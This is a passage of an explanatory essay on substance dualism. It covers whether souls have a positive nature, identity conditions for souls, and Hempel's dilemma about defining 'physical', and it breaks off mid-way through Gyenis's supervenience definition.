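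Nathan suggests that the property could be a quality he calls an *ipseity*, from the Latin word for "self", and that each self has a different one. An ipseity is intrinsic, which means that it is neither a relation to something else nor a tendency to behave in some way. He explains this with two uses of the word "sweet". An apple is sweet if it tastes a certain way to people under normal conditions, which is a fact about its effects, but the sweetness in the taste itself is not a tendency to do anything. Nathan compares an ipseity to a taste rather than a color because a color has to be spread over some area, while a taste need not take up space.

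On this view, a self is often conscious but can exist without consciousness. A self in dreamless sleep still exists because it still has its ipseity. A self might also outlast its body without ever being conscious again. Nathan asks whether such survival would have any value but does not try to answer.

Nathan cites the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins as someone who may have noticed an ipseity. Hopkins wrote that his own self had a taste "more distinctive than the taste of ale or alum". Nathan thinks we may fail to notice such a taste because we never experience anyone else's for contrast. But he sees no reason to think we could know that the quality we experience belongs to the self, and he calls the theory a speculation. His account shows how a soul *could* have a positive nature that continues through sleep, but not what any particular soul's nature is. It also doesn't explain why a thing with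 a taste-like quality should be able to think, which was one of the difficulties for special stuff.

### A nature that cannot be analysed

John Foster thought the search for an analysis was a mistake. He thought even Descartes had only partly abandoned the physical model, because Descartes still tried to say what the self consists of. Foster held that when he attends to himself, he is aware of being in a certain mental state and also of being a certain sort of thing. He could call this nature "subjectness" or "selfhood", but he admitted that such labels are informative only to someone who interprets them by looking inward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zeno Vendler and Geoffrey Madell hold similar positions.

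This is a definition by pointing, and Foster argued that we accept such definitions for other aspects of the mind. Nobody can explain to a person who has never felt pain what it feels like, but the word "pain" still has a meaning. He thought we expect more from a definition of the subject only because we are used to physical things, whose hidden make-up scientists can discover.

The comparison with pain partly supports Foster, since it shows that a word can have a meaning we learn only from our own case. But people can refer to a thing without knowing its nature, as they did with water for thousands of years, so Foster needs the stronger claim that introspection reveals what a subject essentially is. It is plausible that introspection reveals the nature of pain, since there seems to be little more to being a pain than feeling like one, but less plausible that it reveals the nature of the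 thing that has the pain. Hume said he could find no such thing, and even Nathan, who thinks we seem to be aware of a subject, allows that it may appear only hazily. If introspection leaves the subject's nature hazy, it cannot rule out that the subject is a brain.

### Moreland's argument from the concept of a spirit

Moreland agrees with the critics that a purely negative concept of a spirit is inadequate. But he thinks we have a positive one, and he uses this to argue that we are spirits ourselves. His argument has nine steps:

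1. If we understand what it is to be a certain thing, we have an adequate concept of it.
2. An adequate concept of a thing is a distinct positive concept of it.
3. So if we understand what it is to be a certain thing, we have a distinct positive concept of it.
4. We understand what it is for God to be a spirit.
5. So we have a distinct positive concept of God's being a spirit.
6. If matter could think, we would not have that concept.
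7. So matter could not think.
8. We are either thinking matter or thinking spirits.
9. So we are thinking spirits.

A reader can accept step 4 without believing in God, because it concerns what we understand, not what exists. Moreland calls a concept of a thing "distinct" if it includes what is unique to that thing. Someone who knows only that dogs are mammals has no distinct concept of a dog, because cats are mammals too.

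He regards step 6 as the most controversial. He argues that we can describe a spirit positively only by its mental features, such as thought, sensation and desire. If a material thing could also have these features, they would not distinguish spirits from material things, just as being a mammal does not distinguish dogs from cats. Only a negative feature, such as not taking up space, would then distinguish them.

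Moreland considers the objection that two concepts can overlap and still be distinct. Physicists have had several theories of the electron, for example, and the electrons they describe share some properties. Moreland replies that each theory also gave the electron some positive properties of its own. He says that if matter can think, a spirit has no positive properties that matter lacks.

But a thing can have a property by nature or merely happen to have it. Ice is frozen by nature, while frozen peas only happen to be frozen. Moreland defines a spirit as a thing that has mental properties *essentially*. Even if some matter could think, it would not follow that any matter thinks by nature, so a spirit could still differ from thinking matter in a positive way. To defend step 6, Moreland would have to show that if matter could think at all, some matter could think essentially.

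Step 4 is also open to doubt, because McGinn's complaint was that we do not understand what an immaterial substance is. Moreland's standard for understanding strengthens this doubt. He accepts that medieval people talked about water every day without understanding what it is to be water, because they did not know what is special to it. We may be able to talk about spirits without understanding what it is to be one. And anyone more confident that matter could think than that we have a positive concept of a spirit can reverse the argument and conclude, with McGinn, that we lack the concept.

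*On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism* (Moreland, 2023) returns to the charge that the concept of a soul is empty, and presents the critics' case with an invented word, "glumstock". Nobody can take seriously an assertion that glumstock exists if the person making it has no concept of what glumstock is. Critics think "soul" has the same defect. If mental properties are really physical, dualists cannot use them to describe the soul and can only call it "immaterial".

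One of his two answers is that dualists believe they are directly aware of the soul, and do not introduce it mainly as a theoretical posit, as someone might introduce glumstock. In that passage he argues only that this is the basis of their belief, not that they are right. In 2013 he had declined to rely on self-awareness because doing so there would have begged the question.

The other answer is that a thing's capacities are part of its nature, and that a capacity is defined by what it is a capacity for. The capacity to reflect light is optical, and the capacity to feel sad is mental. We describe gold this way too, by its melting point and the acid that dissolves it. For Moreland, then, a list of mental capacities already describes what a soul is. He adds that a capacity can depend on something without belonging to it. If Smith needs a magnet to pick up iron filings, we learn little about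 Smith by studying the magnet. Moreland thinks we likewise learn little about the nature of persons by studying the brains they depend on.

These answers are enough to distinguish "soul" from "glumstock". A soul is something that can feel, think and choose, and everyone knows what those words mean. But a description of capacities may leave out much about the thing that has them. Someone can know that a piano produces music without knowing that it contains strings. As with Descartes's definition, a physicalist can accept the list of capacities and say that it describes a brain. The example of Smith does not rule this out, because it starts with two things we already know are separate.

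### Is matter any better understood?

Locke offered dualists a different defence. He described body as a solid, extended substance that moves other bodies by pushing them, and spirit as a substance that thinks and moves a body by willing. In each case, he argued, we have a clear idea of the qualities but not of the substance that has them. He concluded that this ignorance gives us no more reason to deny that spirits exist than to deny that bodies do. According to *Locke on Substance, Spirit, and the Idea of God*, Henry More had already used basically the same argument against Hobbes.

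Scholars disagree about whether Locke believed in a "bare substratum", a bearer of properties that has none of its own. The parity argument is better if it doesn't assume one. Crane reports Elizabeth Anscombe's objection that people begin by defining a substance as what has properties and end by concluding that in itself it has none. If no such substratum could exist, neither dualists nor physicalists can be faulted for failing to describe it.

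Locke also argued that the qualities of body are as puzzling as those of spirit. We do not know how a soul thinks, but he thought we were equally unable to explain how the parts of a solid body hold together. Some of his contemporaries said that the pressure of the surrounding air held them. Locke asked what then held a particle of air together. His example no longer works, because physicists can now explain how solids hold together by the electrical forces between atoms and the quantum behaviour of electrons.

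In a newer version of the argument, physicists describe matter by its relations to other things and do not say what it is apart from them. An electron, for example, has a certain mass and charge. To have a charge is to attract and repel other charged things according to a law, and to have a mass is, roughly, to resist being pushed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we may be unable to attribute anything to matter beyond an abstract mathematical structure, and that the qualities we experience may be our only source for a more concrete picture. If so, it is unfair to call the soul uniquely mysterious.

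The parity argument is a good answer to the charge that "soul" is meaningless. If a word were meaningless unless we knew the inner nature of the thing it stands for, "electron" would be meaningless too. But a dualist who uses this argument concedes that we do not know the soul's inner nature. Foster thought that we do know it, because each of us grasps the nature of a subject from our own case. A dualist cannot consistently combine his view with Locke's view that we know the inner nature of neither souls nor bodies.

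The parity is also far from complete. Physicists cannot say what an electron is apart from its structure and effects, but they can describe those in great detail, including the exact strength of its charge and how its electric force changes with distance. Dualists have no comparable description of the soul. They can list its mental capacities, but physicalists agree that people have those capacities. Dualists add that whatever has them is not physical, which is the negative claim the critic complained about.

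Locke thought that because we do not know what matter is in itself, we cannot rule out that God gave some of it the power to think. A dualist who admits to not knowing what either matter or spirit is therefore has weak grounds for insisting that the thing that thinks is not a brain.

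## What makes one soul the same soul, and two souls two

A dualist who cannot describe the inner nature of souls might still be able to say whether there is one soul or two, and whether a person has the same soul today as last year. Philosophers call the criteria for answering such questions identity conditions, and several well-known objections to the soul start from the claim that souls have none.

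### Quine's demand

The American philosopher W. V. Quine summed up the demand for identity conditions as "no entity without identity". He objected, for example, to talk of merely possible things. In a passage from "On What There Is" that the website Aphelis reproduces, he asks whether the possible fat man in a doorway and the possible bald man in that doorway are one possible man or two. Nobody knows how to begin answering, and Quine doubted that it makes sense to talk about things if we cannot say when they are the same or different.

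Greimann (2018), in *Are Quine's criteria of adequacy for individuations unduly restrictive?*, considers three readings of the slogan. First, it could mean that we should reject a kind of thing unless we have a method for finding out, in every case, whether one such thing is the same as another. Quine cannot have meant this, because he accepted infinite numbers even though the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether some of them are equal. Second, it could mean that there must be a fact about whether they are the same, even if nobody can discover it. Greimann thinks Quine meant a third thing, that we must be able to explain what it would be for them to be the same. To understand the word "water", we need only know when something is water, but to understand "apple", we must also know what it means to say that these are two apples. On this reading, someone who cannot explain what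 it would be for there to be two souls has not fully explained the word "soul".

For bodies, we seem able to say what makes one the same body and two bodies two. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, held that one thing cannot be in two places at once, and that two things of the same kind cannot be in one place at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, some philosophers call this the place-time-kind principle. Two new coins may look exactly alike, but one is in the left hand and the other in the right. We could in principle trace the path of a coin on the table to find out whether it is the one that was there an hour ago.

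Descartes's soul takes up no space, so it has no location to distinguish it from other souls and no path by which to trace it over time. Location can't distinguish souls on the Nyaya and Samkhya view either, because every soul pervades the whole cosmos and all souls are therefore in the same place.

### Locke, Kant, Strawson and Perry

Locke asked what would happen if a person's consciousness moved from one soul to another. Suppose a soul remembers doing everything a certain woman has done. It then loses all those memories to a second soul, which now remembers her tenth birthday as its own. In the chapter *Of Identity and Diversity*, Locke concludes that if such a transfer can happen, "two thinking substances may make but one person". For him, a change of soul matters no more than a change of clothes, because a person's identity reaches back as far as that person's consciousness of past actions.

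If Locke is right, a person does not need the same soul to be the same person. But his example doesn't show that souls lack identity conditions, because he assumes from the start that there are two souls.

Immanuel Kant extended the idea in the first edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). When an elastic ball hits a similar ball in a straight line, it passes on all its motion. Kant imagined a series of thinking substances that pass on their mental states in the same way, together with the consciousness of those states. The last substance would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own. Locke would call the whole series one person. Kant disagreed, but he thought the last substance would have no way of telling. He concluded that we cannot learn from our own consciousness whether our souls are permanent.

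This is a problem for dualists who rely on introspection. Even if Foster and Goetz are right that we are directly aware of ourselves as subjects, being aware of a subject today does not by itself make someone aware that it is the same subject as yesterday.

In a passage that Kasmirli quotes in *Individuating souls*, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson asked how we could count souls at a single moment. He argued that we have no clear concept of a kind of thing unless we know the difference between one of them and two. Philosophers who treat persons as basic can count minds by counting people, but followers of Descartes cannot, because they think the number of people depends on the number of souls. Strawson imagined telling a dualist professor that whenever the professor speaks, a thousand souls are thinking the same thoughts and having exactly similar experiences, and asking how the professor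 could show that there is only one.

The professor could answer that one soul is enough to explain what he says, so there is no reason to believe in the other 999. That is a sensible answer to how he knows there is only one, but Strawson also asked what the difference between one soul and a thousand would be. The professor might say that if he had a toothache, a thousand souls would mean a thousand toothaches, and so far more suffering. But we ordinarily count toothaches by counting the people who have them. Lowe used this point against the bundle theory, but it is also a problem for the dualist.

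John Perry's dialogue on immortality, which Speaks (2005), in *The self, part I*, works through, brings the doubt into everyday life. A woman named Weirob asks her friend Miller how he knows that she is the person he met before, if she is a soul that nobody can see or touch. Miller tries four answers:

1. Each body necessarily has its own soul. But then a soul could not outlive its body, and Miller is defending the possibility of an afterlife.
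2. Experience has taught him that the same soul goes with the same body, much as people learn which chocolates have which filling. Weirob replies that people learn about chocolates by biting into them, and he cannot bite into her soul.
3. He recognizes her argumentative character, and character goes with the soul. Weirob replies that a new soul with the same character could replace the old one every minute without his noticing.
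4. He knows that in his own case one soul stays with one body, and he infers that other people are the same. But he may be aware only of his thoughts and feelings, and not of a soul that has them.

Speaks considers Weirob's reply to the third answer weak, because we could raise the same doubt about material objects. Someone might replace a man's desk every night with a perfect copy, but we don't usually conclude from that possibility that he doesn't know his own desk. Speaks thinks Weirob should have asked whether a soul has its character necessarily. If it does, character is enough to identify people and the soul seems unnecessary. If not, Miller still has to justify his belief that a soul and its character go together.

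### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

If someone shuffles two identical eggs behind a screen, there is still a fact about which egg was on the left, even if nobody can tell. But if a rock band splits up and each half tours under the old name, a fan could know everything about the members, the songs and the contracts and still wonder which band is the original, and there may be nothing further to find out.

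Dualists usually think souls are like the eggs. Kant's and Perry's examples do not count against this view, because Weirob can suppose that a new soul has replaced an old one only if there is a fact about which soul is which. A critic who concludes that there is no such fact would also need to assume that somebody could discover every fact about souls.

Weirob's doubt does support a different argument. We know who our friends are, and we could not know this if they were souls that nobody can observe, so they are not souls. A dualist can reply that we could still know it, because one lasting soul is a simpler explanation of a friend's steady character than a new soul every minute.

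### Berger's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for the Soul Theory of Personal Identity*, Berger objects to the claim that a person stays the same person *because* the person's soul stays the same. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne makes this claim in *Are We Bodies or Souls?*, arguing that being the same person consists in having the same soul. Berger is willing to grant that souls exist, and he says explicitly that his objection is not about knowledge. He asks whether souls change.

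If souls can change, we need to know what makes a changed soul the same soul, which is the question we already had about persons. Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler whose minds trade bodies. Berger imagines two souls that trade all their mental states. Has each soul survived with new thoughts, or has each become the other? If a soul's mental states make it the soul it is, the soul theory gives the same answers as the psychological continuity theory of personal identity and has the same problems. One problem is that a soul might split into two souls that are equally continuous with it. Because they are two, they cannot both be the original, and there is no reason to choose one over the other.

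Suppose that souls do not change, or that their thoughts change but their identity does not depend on those thoughts. Berger concedes that such a soul would, in a way, explain why a person persists. But he asks why the same soul stays with a body that changes a great deal, which extends Jaegwon Kim's question of which soul acts on which body. If the soul goes wherever the person's memories and character go, then psychology seems to determine who is who, and if it always stays with the body, then the body seems to determine it. Berger thinks the soul adds nothing to the explanation in either case.

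He also considers the reply that God keeps each soul with its body. If God does so because the body still belongs to the same person, then something other than the soul already makes that person the same. If the person is the same only because God decides so, God could decide it without using a soul.

The argument is stronger against changing souls than against unchanging ones. A taxi driver may stay in one car all day, and we may not know why, but the sameness of the car isn't what makes him the same man. Likewise, a soul could always follow a person's body without the body being what makes it the same soul. Berger is right that dualists need to explain what keeps soul and body together, but the missing explanation is a gap in their theory and does not make the soul redundant.

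Trenton Merricks, whom Berger discusses, denies that persistence requires criteria. A dualist could say it is simply a fact that today's soul is the same as yesterday's. Berger answers that a physicalist could say the same about a wholly physical person. That is a good reason not to believe in souls merely to explain personal identity, though Berger acknowledges that there might be other reasons to believe in them.

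### Individuation and thisness

Taliaferro (1986), in *Dualism and the Problem of Individuation*, treats the demand to say what makes souls distinct as a popular objection to dualism and to dualist beliefs about the afterlife. The philosopher H. D. Lewis had defended the idea that distinct people could go on existing after every physical object had ceased to exist, when there would be no bodies to tell them apart.

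A dualist can reply by asking what makes two places distinct. Two coins are distinct because they are in different places. If the places are distinct only because different things are in them, the explanation is circular. If the places are just distinct, then some things can be distinct without anything making them so, and perhaps souls can be too.

Swinburne (1994), in *Thisness*, defines an individual as having thisness if there could be a different individual with all the same properties. He holds that souls have thisness, that material objects might have it, and that times and places do not. On this view, a soul's character and history do not make it the soul it is. Hasker (2021), in *Swinburne's Are We Bodies or Souls?*, quotes Swinburne's conclusion that any of infinitely many other souls could have lived a life exactly like his.

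*Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity* (Adams, 1979) defends thisness, which can look like a mere name for the missing answer, with arguments that do not assume there are souls. Adams defines thisness as the property of being identical with a particular individual, and asks whether it always reduces to qualities. Leibniz thought so, because he held that two things must always differ in some quality. Adams's first counterexample, taken from Max Black, is a universe that contains only two iron globes, which have always been exactly alike in size, shape, color and composition. Their relations are also alike, since each is two diameters away from a globe just like itself. Yet there are two globes, because nothing can be at a distance from itself.

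In an argument about minds, Adams also imagines that he has a twin somewhere in the universe whose life is just like his own, except that one night, when both are 27, Adams dreams of a dragon with ten horns and the twin dreams of one with seven. They are clearly two people, and they were already two at 22, before anything had happened to distinguish them, so their being two cannot depend on the dreams. If both had dreamed of a seven-horned dragon, there would still have been two people, with no difference in quality between them.

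To show why this matters, Adams returns to the two globes, names them Castor and Pollux, and imagines that both are inhabited and one will be destroyed. A universe in which Castor is destroyed has all the same qualities as one in which Pollux is destroyed. But for someone who lives on Castor, the difference is whether they die or somebody else does.

It is hard to find anything wrong with the description of a universe with two such globes, though Leibniz's followers can deny that such a universe is possible. If Adams is right, dualists did not invent thisness to protect souls. It also doesn't turn a soul into a featureless core that could have been anything. Adams thinks a person could not have been a plutonium atom or a football game.

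His examples help less with souls than they may seem to. We know there are two globes because there is a distance between them. We can accept that the twins were two people at 22 because they had two bodies in different parts of the universe. If we replace the twins with two souls that have never had bodies, nothing shows that there were two souls before the dreams rather than one that later divided. Thisness explains how two souls could be exactly alike, but it does little to answer Strawson, because it implies only that a thousand souls would have a thousand thisnesses.

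Hasker is also a dualist, but he thinks souls don't need thisness. In his view, a soul emerges from a brain once the brain is sufficiently developed, and it is the soul it is because it emerged from that brain, at that time and in that way. Any soul that had emerged from Hasker's brain in the same way would have been his. Swinburne has to say that no law of nature could determine which of infinitely many possible souls a fetus gets, and he holds that God decides. Hasker points out that if bees and wasps are conscious, God would have to make this decision very often.

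Hasker's account gives souls definite identity conditions, and a soul could keep them after its body died, since its origin would not change. But these conditions depend on bodies, so the account would not cover angels or any other soul that never had a brain. It rules out Strawson's thousand souls only if each brain produces exactly one soul.

### Do physical things meet the demand?

Greimann argues that nothing meets Quine's demand as Quine understood it. Ordinary bodies have vague boundaries, so Quine replaced them with the contents of regions of space and time. Two such objects are the same if they fill the same region. Regions are the same if they contain the same points, and points are the same if they have the same coordinates. Coordinates are numbers, which Quine treated as sets, and sets are the same if they have the same members. But the members of these sets are also sets, so the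 explanation relies on the sameness of sets, which it was supposed to explain. Quine had rejected Donald Davidson's account of events for a similar fault. Davidson said that events are the same if they have the same causes and effects, which are themselves events.

Critics of the soul therefore can't use Quine's strictest standard without also rejecting the existence of physical objects. They can still use a looser one, since people can count apples without a perfect definition of an apple.

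Some physical things may fail even a looser standard. Greimann reports the view of Steven French and Décio Krause that the physical facts do not determine which quantum particle is which at different times. If two electrons collide and fly apart, there may be no fact about which of them came from the left. This is a good reason not to reject souls merely because we cannot trace them. But physicists can still count two electrons, because each adds a fixed amount of charge, while dualists have no similar way to count souls.

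Physicalists also have a version of Strawson's problem. A brain has no sharp edge, and if we leave out any one atom at its surface, what remains could apparently support consciousness just as well. Unger, in *The Mental Problems of the Many*, suggests that where we think there is one brain there may be many billions of overlapping brains. They might all support a single self, or there might be billions of experiencers where we think there is one. A physicalist can answer that things that share nearly all their parts count as one for ordinary purposes, just as we count one cloud although its edge is vague. Dualists who believe that souls have no parts cannot give this answer about Strawson's thousand souls. Even for physicalists, the answer is less satisfying for minds than for clouds, because it seems strange that the number of people in pain should depend on how we choose to count.

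### Could someone partly exist?

Some dualists use the question of identity to argue for the soul. Geoffrey Madell published a version of the argument in 1981, and Howard Robinson has developed it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument starts with a wooden table. That table presumably could not have been made of ice, but it probably could have contained 5 percent different wood. Somewhere in between, there is no fact about whether it would have been the same table. Some of its matter would have been the same and some different, and there is nothing more to know.

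The same is true of a human body. Suppose that Jones's parents had conceived a child from the same egg and a sperm in which some of the molecules were different. With enough differences, there would be no fact about whether the child's body was Jones's body. Now Jones asks whether *he* would have existed. There are three possible answers:

1. He would have existed or he would not, even if nobody can tell which.
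2. There is no fact about it.
3. He would have existed to some degree.

Madell and Robinson reject the third answer. Suppose the child's life would have been exactly like Jones's, and the two bodies would have shared 85 percent of their matter. Which 85 percent of the child's experiences would have been Jones's? Madell wrote that any state of consciousness he can imagine "either is or is not mine".

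Against the second answer, they imagine Jones learning that the fertilized egg he came from had split in two and that the other half died. He thinks that if his half had died instead, he would never have existed, although someone very like him would have. It is hard to believe there is no fact about whether he would have existed. That leaves the first answer, that there is always a fact. But anything with parts could have had some of its parts without the others, so in some cases there is no fact about its identity. The mind must therefore have no parts. Since the body has many, the mind is not the body.

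The main objection is that personal identity may sometimes be indeterminate, as Derek Parfit and others have argued. The example of the split egg shows at most that there is a fact about identity in *that* case. Madell and Robinson ask how there could be a fact in some cases and none in others, but this is common. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, and there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. Madell and Robinson can reply that we can easily picture a man who is nearly bald, whereas Jones cannot picture himself nearly existing.

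However, what Jones can picture from the inside may be a poor guide. In *The Simplicity of the Soul*, Bennett (1967) imagines that a man named Smith physically divides, and each half grows into a complete person with Smith's memories. Beforehand, a follower of Descartes tells Smith that only one of the two will be him, and that he will know which. Afterwards, each thinks the prediction was right because it seems plain to him that he is Smith. They cannot both be Smith, so the feeling that there is a definite answer does not show that there is one.

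In a similar case from Swinburne, a surgeon will put the two halves of Alexandra's cerebrum into two other people's heads and then kill one of those people, and she may choose which. Swinburne thinks there is surely a truth about whether she will survive. Hasker calls this "persuasion, not argument", because it repeats the claim that the other side denies. He describes Tubby, a creature shaped like a rugby ball that expects to divide in two and isn't troubled, because it regards each successor as continuing its life. But indeterminacy raises a difficulty too. Bennett admits that he does not know what Smith should feel if one of his successors will be happy and the other miserable.

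The argument also works only if no complex physical object has thisness. If brains had it, there could be a fact about whether a brain made of partly different matter would have been the same brain, and Jones could be his brain. Adams's globes are complex physical objects, and Swinburne allows that material objects might have thisness. A dualist who uses the globes to defend the thisness of souls therefore needs some other reason to deny it to brains.

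## What "physical" and "non-physical" mean

Dualists describe the soul as non-physical, and that description is only as clear as the word "physical". The obvious way to define the word is to defer to physicists. Ney reports in *Physicalism, Not Scientism* that philosophers usually formulate physicalism roughly as the claim that "the world is simply the way physics says it is". But physicists have changed their minds several times about what the world contains and will probably do so again.

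### Hempel's dilemma

In 1980 the philosopher Carl Hempel criticized the idea that the language of physics could serve as the language of all the sciences. He asked which physics its supporters had in mind. They could not mean the physics of the eighteenth century, when physicists explained heat by a "caloric fluid" that does not exist. They could not mean current physics either, because that will change too. Hempel did not discuss future physics in this passage, as Firt, Hemmo and Shenker point out in *Hempel’s Dilemma* (2022). Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor did so in 1990, and philosophers now use the name "Hempel's dilemma" for an argument about what exists:

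1. If "physical" means whatever current physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false, because current physics is almost certainly incomplete.
2. If "physical" means whatever a final physics will describe, physicalism is empty, because nobody knows what that physics will contain.

There are good reasons to think current physics is incomplete. Physicists have not yet combined quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They have also been wrong before about being nearly finished. In 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, Albert Michelson wrote that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws, and that the chance of anyone replacing them was "exceedingly remote".

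Defining "physical" by a final physics raises a different problem. The definition cannot leave anything out, but it does not tell us what is physical. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, distinguishes a future theory from an ideal one. We do not know what a future theory will contain, and it might contain minds. An ideal theory accounts for everything by definition, so if "physical" means whatever an ideal theory describes, physicalism is true no matter what exists.

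The word "non-physical" has the same two problems. If "physical" refers to current physics, a particle discovered next year will be as non-physical as a soul. If it refers to an ideal physics, nothing real could be non-physical, and dualists would contradict themselves by saying non-physical souls exist.

### Is there a real question?

In a passage from "There is No Question of Physicalism" that Buzaglo quotes in *Two construals of Hempel’s dilemma* (2024), Crane and Mellor recall that seventeenth-century materialists took matter to be solid, inert and impenetrable, and thought one piece of it could affect another only by touching it. Physicists later found that almost all of this was wrong. Physicalists then stopped telling physicists what matter must be like and agreed to accept whatever a true and complete physics contained. Crane and Mellor thought this left physicalists without a doctrine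 worth arguing about.

Philip Pettit replied by defining physicalism as the view that microphysical entities make up everything and microphysical laws govern everything. In *Reply to Pettit*, Crane (1993) conceded that he and Mellor had "exaggerated". Some dualists believe in immaterial minds that are not composed of anything, which Pettit's definition rules out, so there is at least a real question about whether such minds exist. But Crane did not think answering it would settle whether physicalism is true. He accepted that he had only physical parts, and held that he might still have mental properties that were not physical.

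Crane's concession matters a good deal to the dispute over souls, because we can ask whether a person consists entirely of the kinds of particles found in rocks and trees, and list those particles, without defining "physical". Hempel's dilemma is therefore a greater obstacle to stating the dispute over property dualism than to stating the dispute over souls.

The linguist Noam Chomsky went further than Crane and Mellor. He argued that we cannot even state the problem of how mind relates to body, because we have no definite concept of body. Descartes could state it because he thought of a body as something that takes up space and moves other bodies by pushing them. Newton's theory of gravity ruined that concept, since the Sun attracts the Earth without touching it. In Chomsky's view, nobody has found a definite concept to replace it, and physicists add whatever they need to their theories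 and call the result physical. He was willing to consider the idea that the mental is the neurophysiological at a higher level, but "only as a guide to inquiry".

Chomsky is right that Descartes's version of the problem depended on a false theory of bodies, but another version may survive. Someone can ask, without using the word "body", whether pain is a basic feature of the world or results entirely from things that feel nothing. This question is clear only if the idea of feeling is clear.

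### Staying with current physics

Some physicalists reply that current physics is good enough for the purpose. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in 1978 that brains consist of neurons and neurons consist of ordinary matter, which physicists already understand very well. He concluded that we would learn nothing about the mind from revolutions in the physics of black holes or the early universe.

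Firt and colleagues think it is too early to say so. Quantum mechanics represents an unmeasured particle as a combination of several possible results, but a measurement yields only one. A few physicists and philosophers have conjectured that a conscious observer causes this. If they were right, a deep puzzle in physics would directly concern the mind. Gyenis answers that no standard textbook includes the mind in the theory. He adds that some versions of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's, make the same predictions without giving observers any special role.

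Smart may well be right about neurons, but he starts by assuming that the mind is the brain, which dualists deny. At best, he shows how a physicalist can ignore future physics. He doesn't give dualists and physicalists a shared meaning for "physical".

Andrew Melnyk accepts that "physical" refers to current physics and argues that physicalists need only consider current physics likelier to be true than its present rivals. He does not count theories that nobody has thought of yet as rivals. This makes physicalism a reasonable view to prefer, but not necessarily one to believe, because a theory can be likelier than each of its rivals and still probably be false.

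### A test case

Suppose that future physicists cannot predict how certain particles behave without positing a new basic property besides mass and charge. Suppose also that this property is a very simple feeling, and that nothing unconscious explains it.

Most physicalists today would regard this as a defeat, since they believe feelings result from things that do not feel. In a partial precedent, nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically, failed, and accepted electromagnetic fields as basic. The philosopher Jeffrey Poland conjectures that physicists will find a place for the mental in a similar way.

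A good definition should therefore count the basic feeling as non-physical and any unsurprising discovery, such as a new kind of charge, as physical. Defining "physical" by current physics excludes both properties, and defining it by future physics includes both.

### Repairs to the definition

One repair is to define the physical by examples. Rocks, trees and tables are physical, and so is any property we need to explain things like them. Barbara Montero objects that if idealism is true, rocks consist of experiences and are poor examples of the physical. This matters little in a debate between dualists and physicalists, because both reject idealism. The test case is a harder problem. The basic feeling counts as physical if every electron has it, since rocks then contain it, but as non-physical if it occurs only in brains. Yet where the feeling occurs seems irrelevant to whether physicalists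 were right about it.

Jessica Wilson repairs the definition differently, by adding a "no fundamental mentality" condition. On her view, the physical is what physicists describe at the most basic level, now or in the future, provided that it is not fundamentally mental. This correctly classifies the basic feeling as non-physical and the new charge as physical. The condition exposes physicalism to refutation rather than protecting it, because discovering the basic feeling would show that physicalism is false.

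The more serious objection is that Wilson's condition relies on the word "mental". In *A Dilemma about the Mental*, Dove and Elpidorou (2020) argue that the condition is trivial if "mental" has its current meaning, because our current understanding of the mental is probably false and so nothing fundamental fits it. They argue that the condition is empty if "mental" instead means whatever a final theory of the mind will describe. Their argument seems too strong. If electrons turned out to feel pain, nobody would need a finished theory of the mind to see that this counted against physicalism. The condition is less clear for a basic property that is about something but involves no feeling, since philosophers disagree about what makes something mental.

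A simpler definition is that the physical is the non-mental. Under this definition, it would be a contradiction to call pain itself physical, so physicalists who adopt it have to say that pain depends entirely on what is non-mental. Montero recommended asking whether the mind is fundamentally non-mental instead of whether it is physical. She thought that we understand "mental" better than "physical", and that the new question has little to do with what physicists discover.

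The definition handles both cases in the test correctly, but it counts too much as physical. Some biologists once believed in a vital force that made living things grow and heal. If such a force existed and had no mental properties, it would count as physical, although its defenders thought they were opposing materialism. The liberated self of the Nyaya school, which has no knowledge, desire or pleasure, might count as physical too. The definition also becomes circular if a dualist defines "mental" as "non-physical", so one of the two words needs an independent definition.

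Alyssa Ney avoids the dilemma by treating physicalism as an attitude rather than a claim. In her view, it is something like an oath to believe only in what the best physics of the day describes. An oath cannot be false, and it is not empty, because it commits people to doing something. Someone who takes it today believes in electrons but not in the basic feeling. If physicists later add the feeling to their theories, the same person starts to believe in it without breaking the oath.

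The oath therefore does not contradict dualism. After the discovery, a physicalist of this kind and a property dualist could agree about everything that exists. The oath also needs a justification. A patient who promises to follow a doctor's advice usually does so because the doctor tends to be right about illness. Likewise, anyone who promises to follow physicists on whether there are souls needs some reason to think physicists would have found souls if there were any. Firt and colleagues add that it is hard to stay fully committed to theories one knows to have gaps and mistakes.

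The last repair defines the physical by structure and dynamics. Brie Gertler takes this approach, which is also associated with David Chalmers. Structure is how things are arranged and related, and dynamics is how they change. A property is physical if a description of structure and dynamics captures everything about it. There may be nothing more to a charge than its pattern of attractions and repulsions, so a new kind of charge would be physical. The basic feeling would not be physical, because a description of how it moves particles would leave out what it feels like. This definition also explains a point the test case passed over, that physicists would need something other than experiments to know that the new property was a feeling, because experiments would show them only what it does.

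Two difficulties remain. First, if matter has some inner nature beyond its structure and effects, as the newer version of Locke's argument suggests it may, that nature is non-physical by this definition even if it has nothing to do with minds. Second, a soul whose thoughts followed exact laws would have its own structure and dynamics, and if it could be completely described in those terms, it would count as physical even if no part of it were in space. A dualist can answer that no such description would be complete, because it would omit how the thoughts feel. A physicalist who thinks feelings are only complicated structure will reply that the definition is acceptable but dualists have misapplied it.

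### Gyenis's proposal

Gyenis does not try to define "physical". He replaces physicalism with a claim about what scientific theories can tell apart. Each theory provides descriptions of what might happen in a region of space over a period of time. For a theory *T* and a region *R*, let *e*(*T*, *R*) be the set of *T*'s descriptions that fit what people observe in *R*, as closely as *T* requires. A theory *T* then "supervenes" on another theory *U* if, for any two regions *R*₁ and *R*₂:

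*e*(*T*, *R*₁) ≠ *e*(*T*, *R*₂) implies *e*(*U*, *R*₁) ≠ *e*(*U*, *R*₂).

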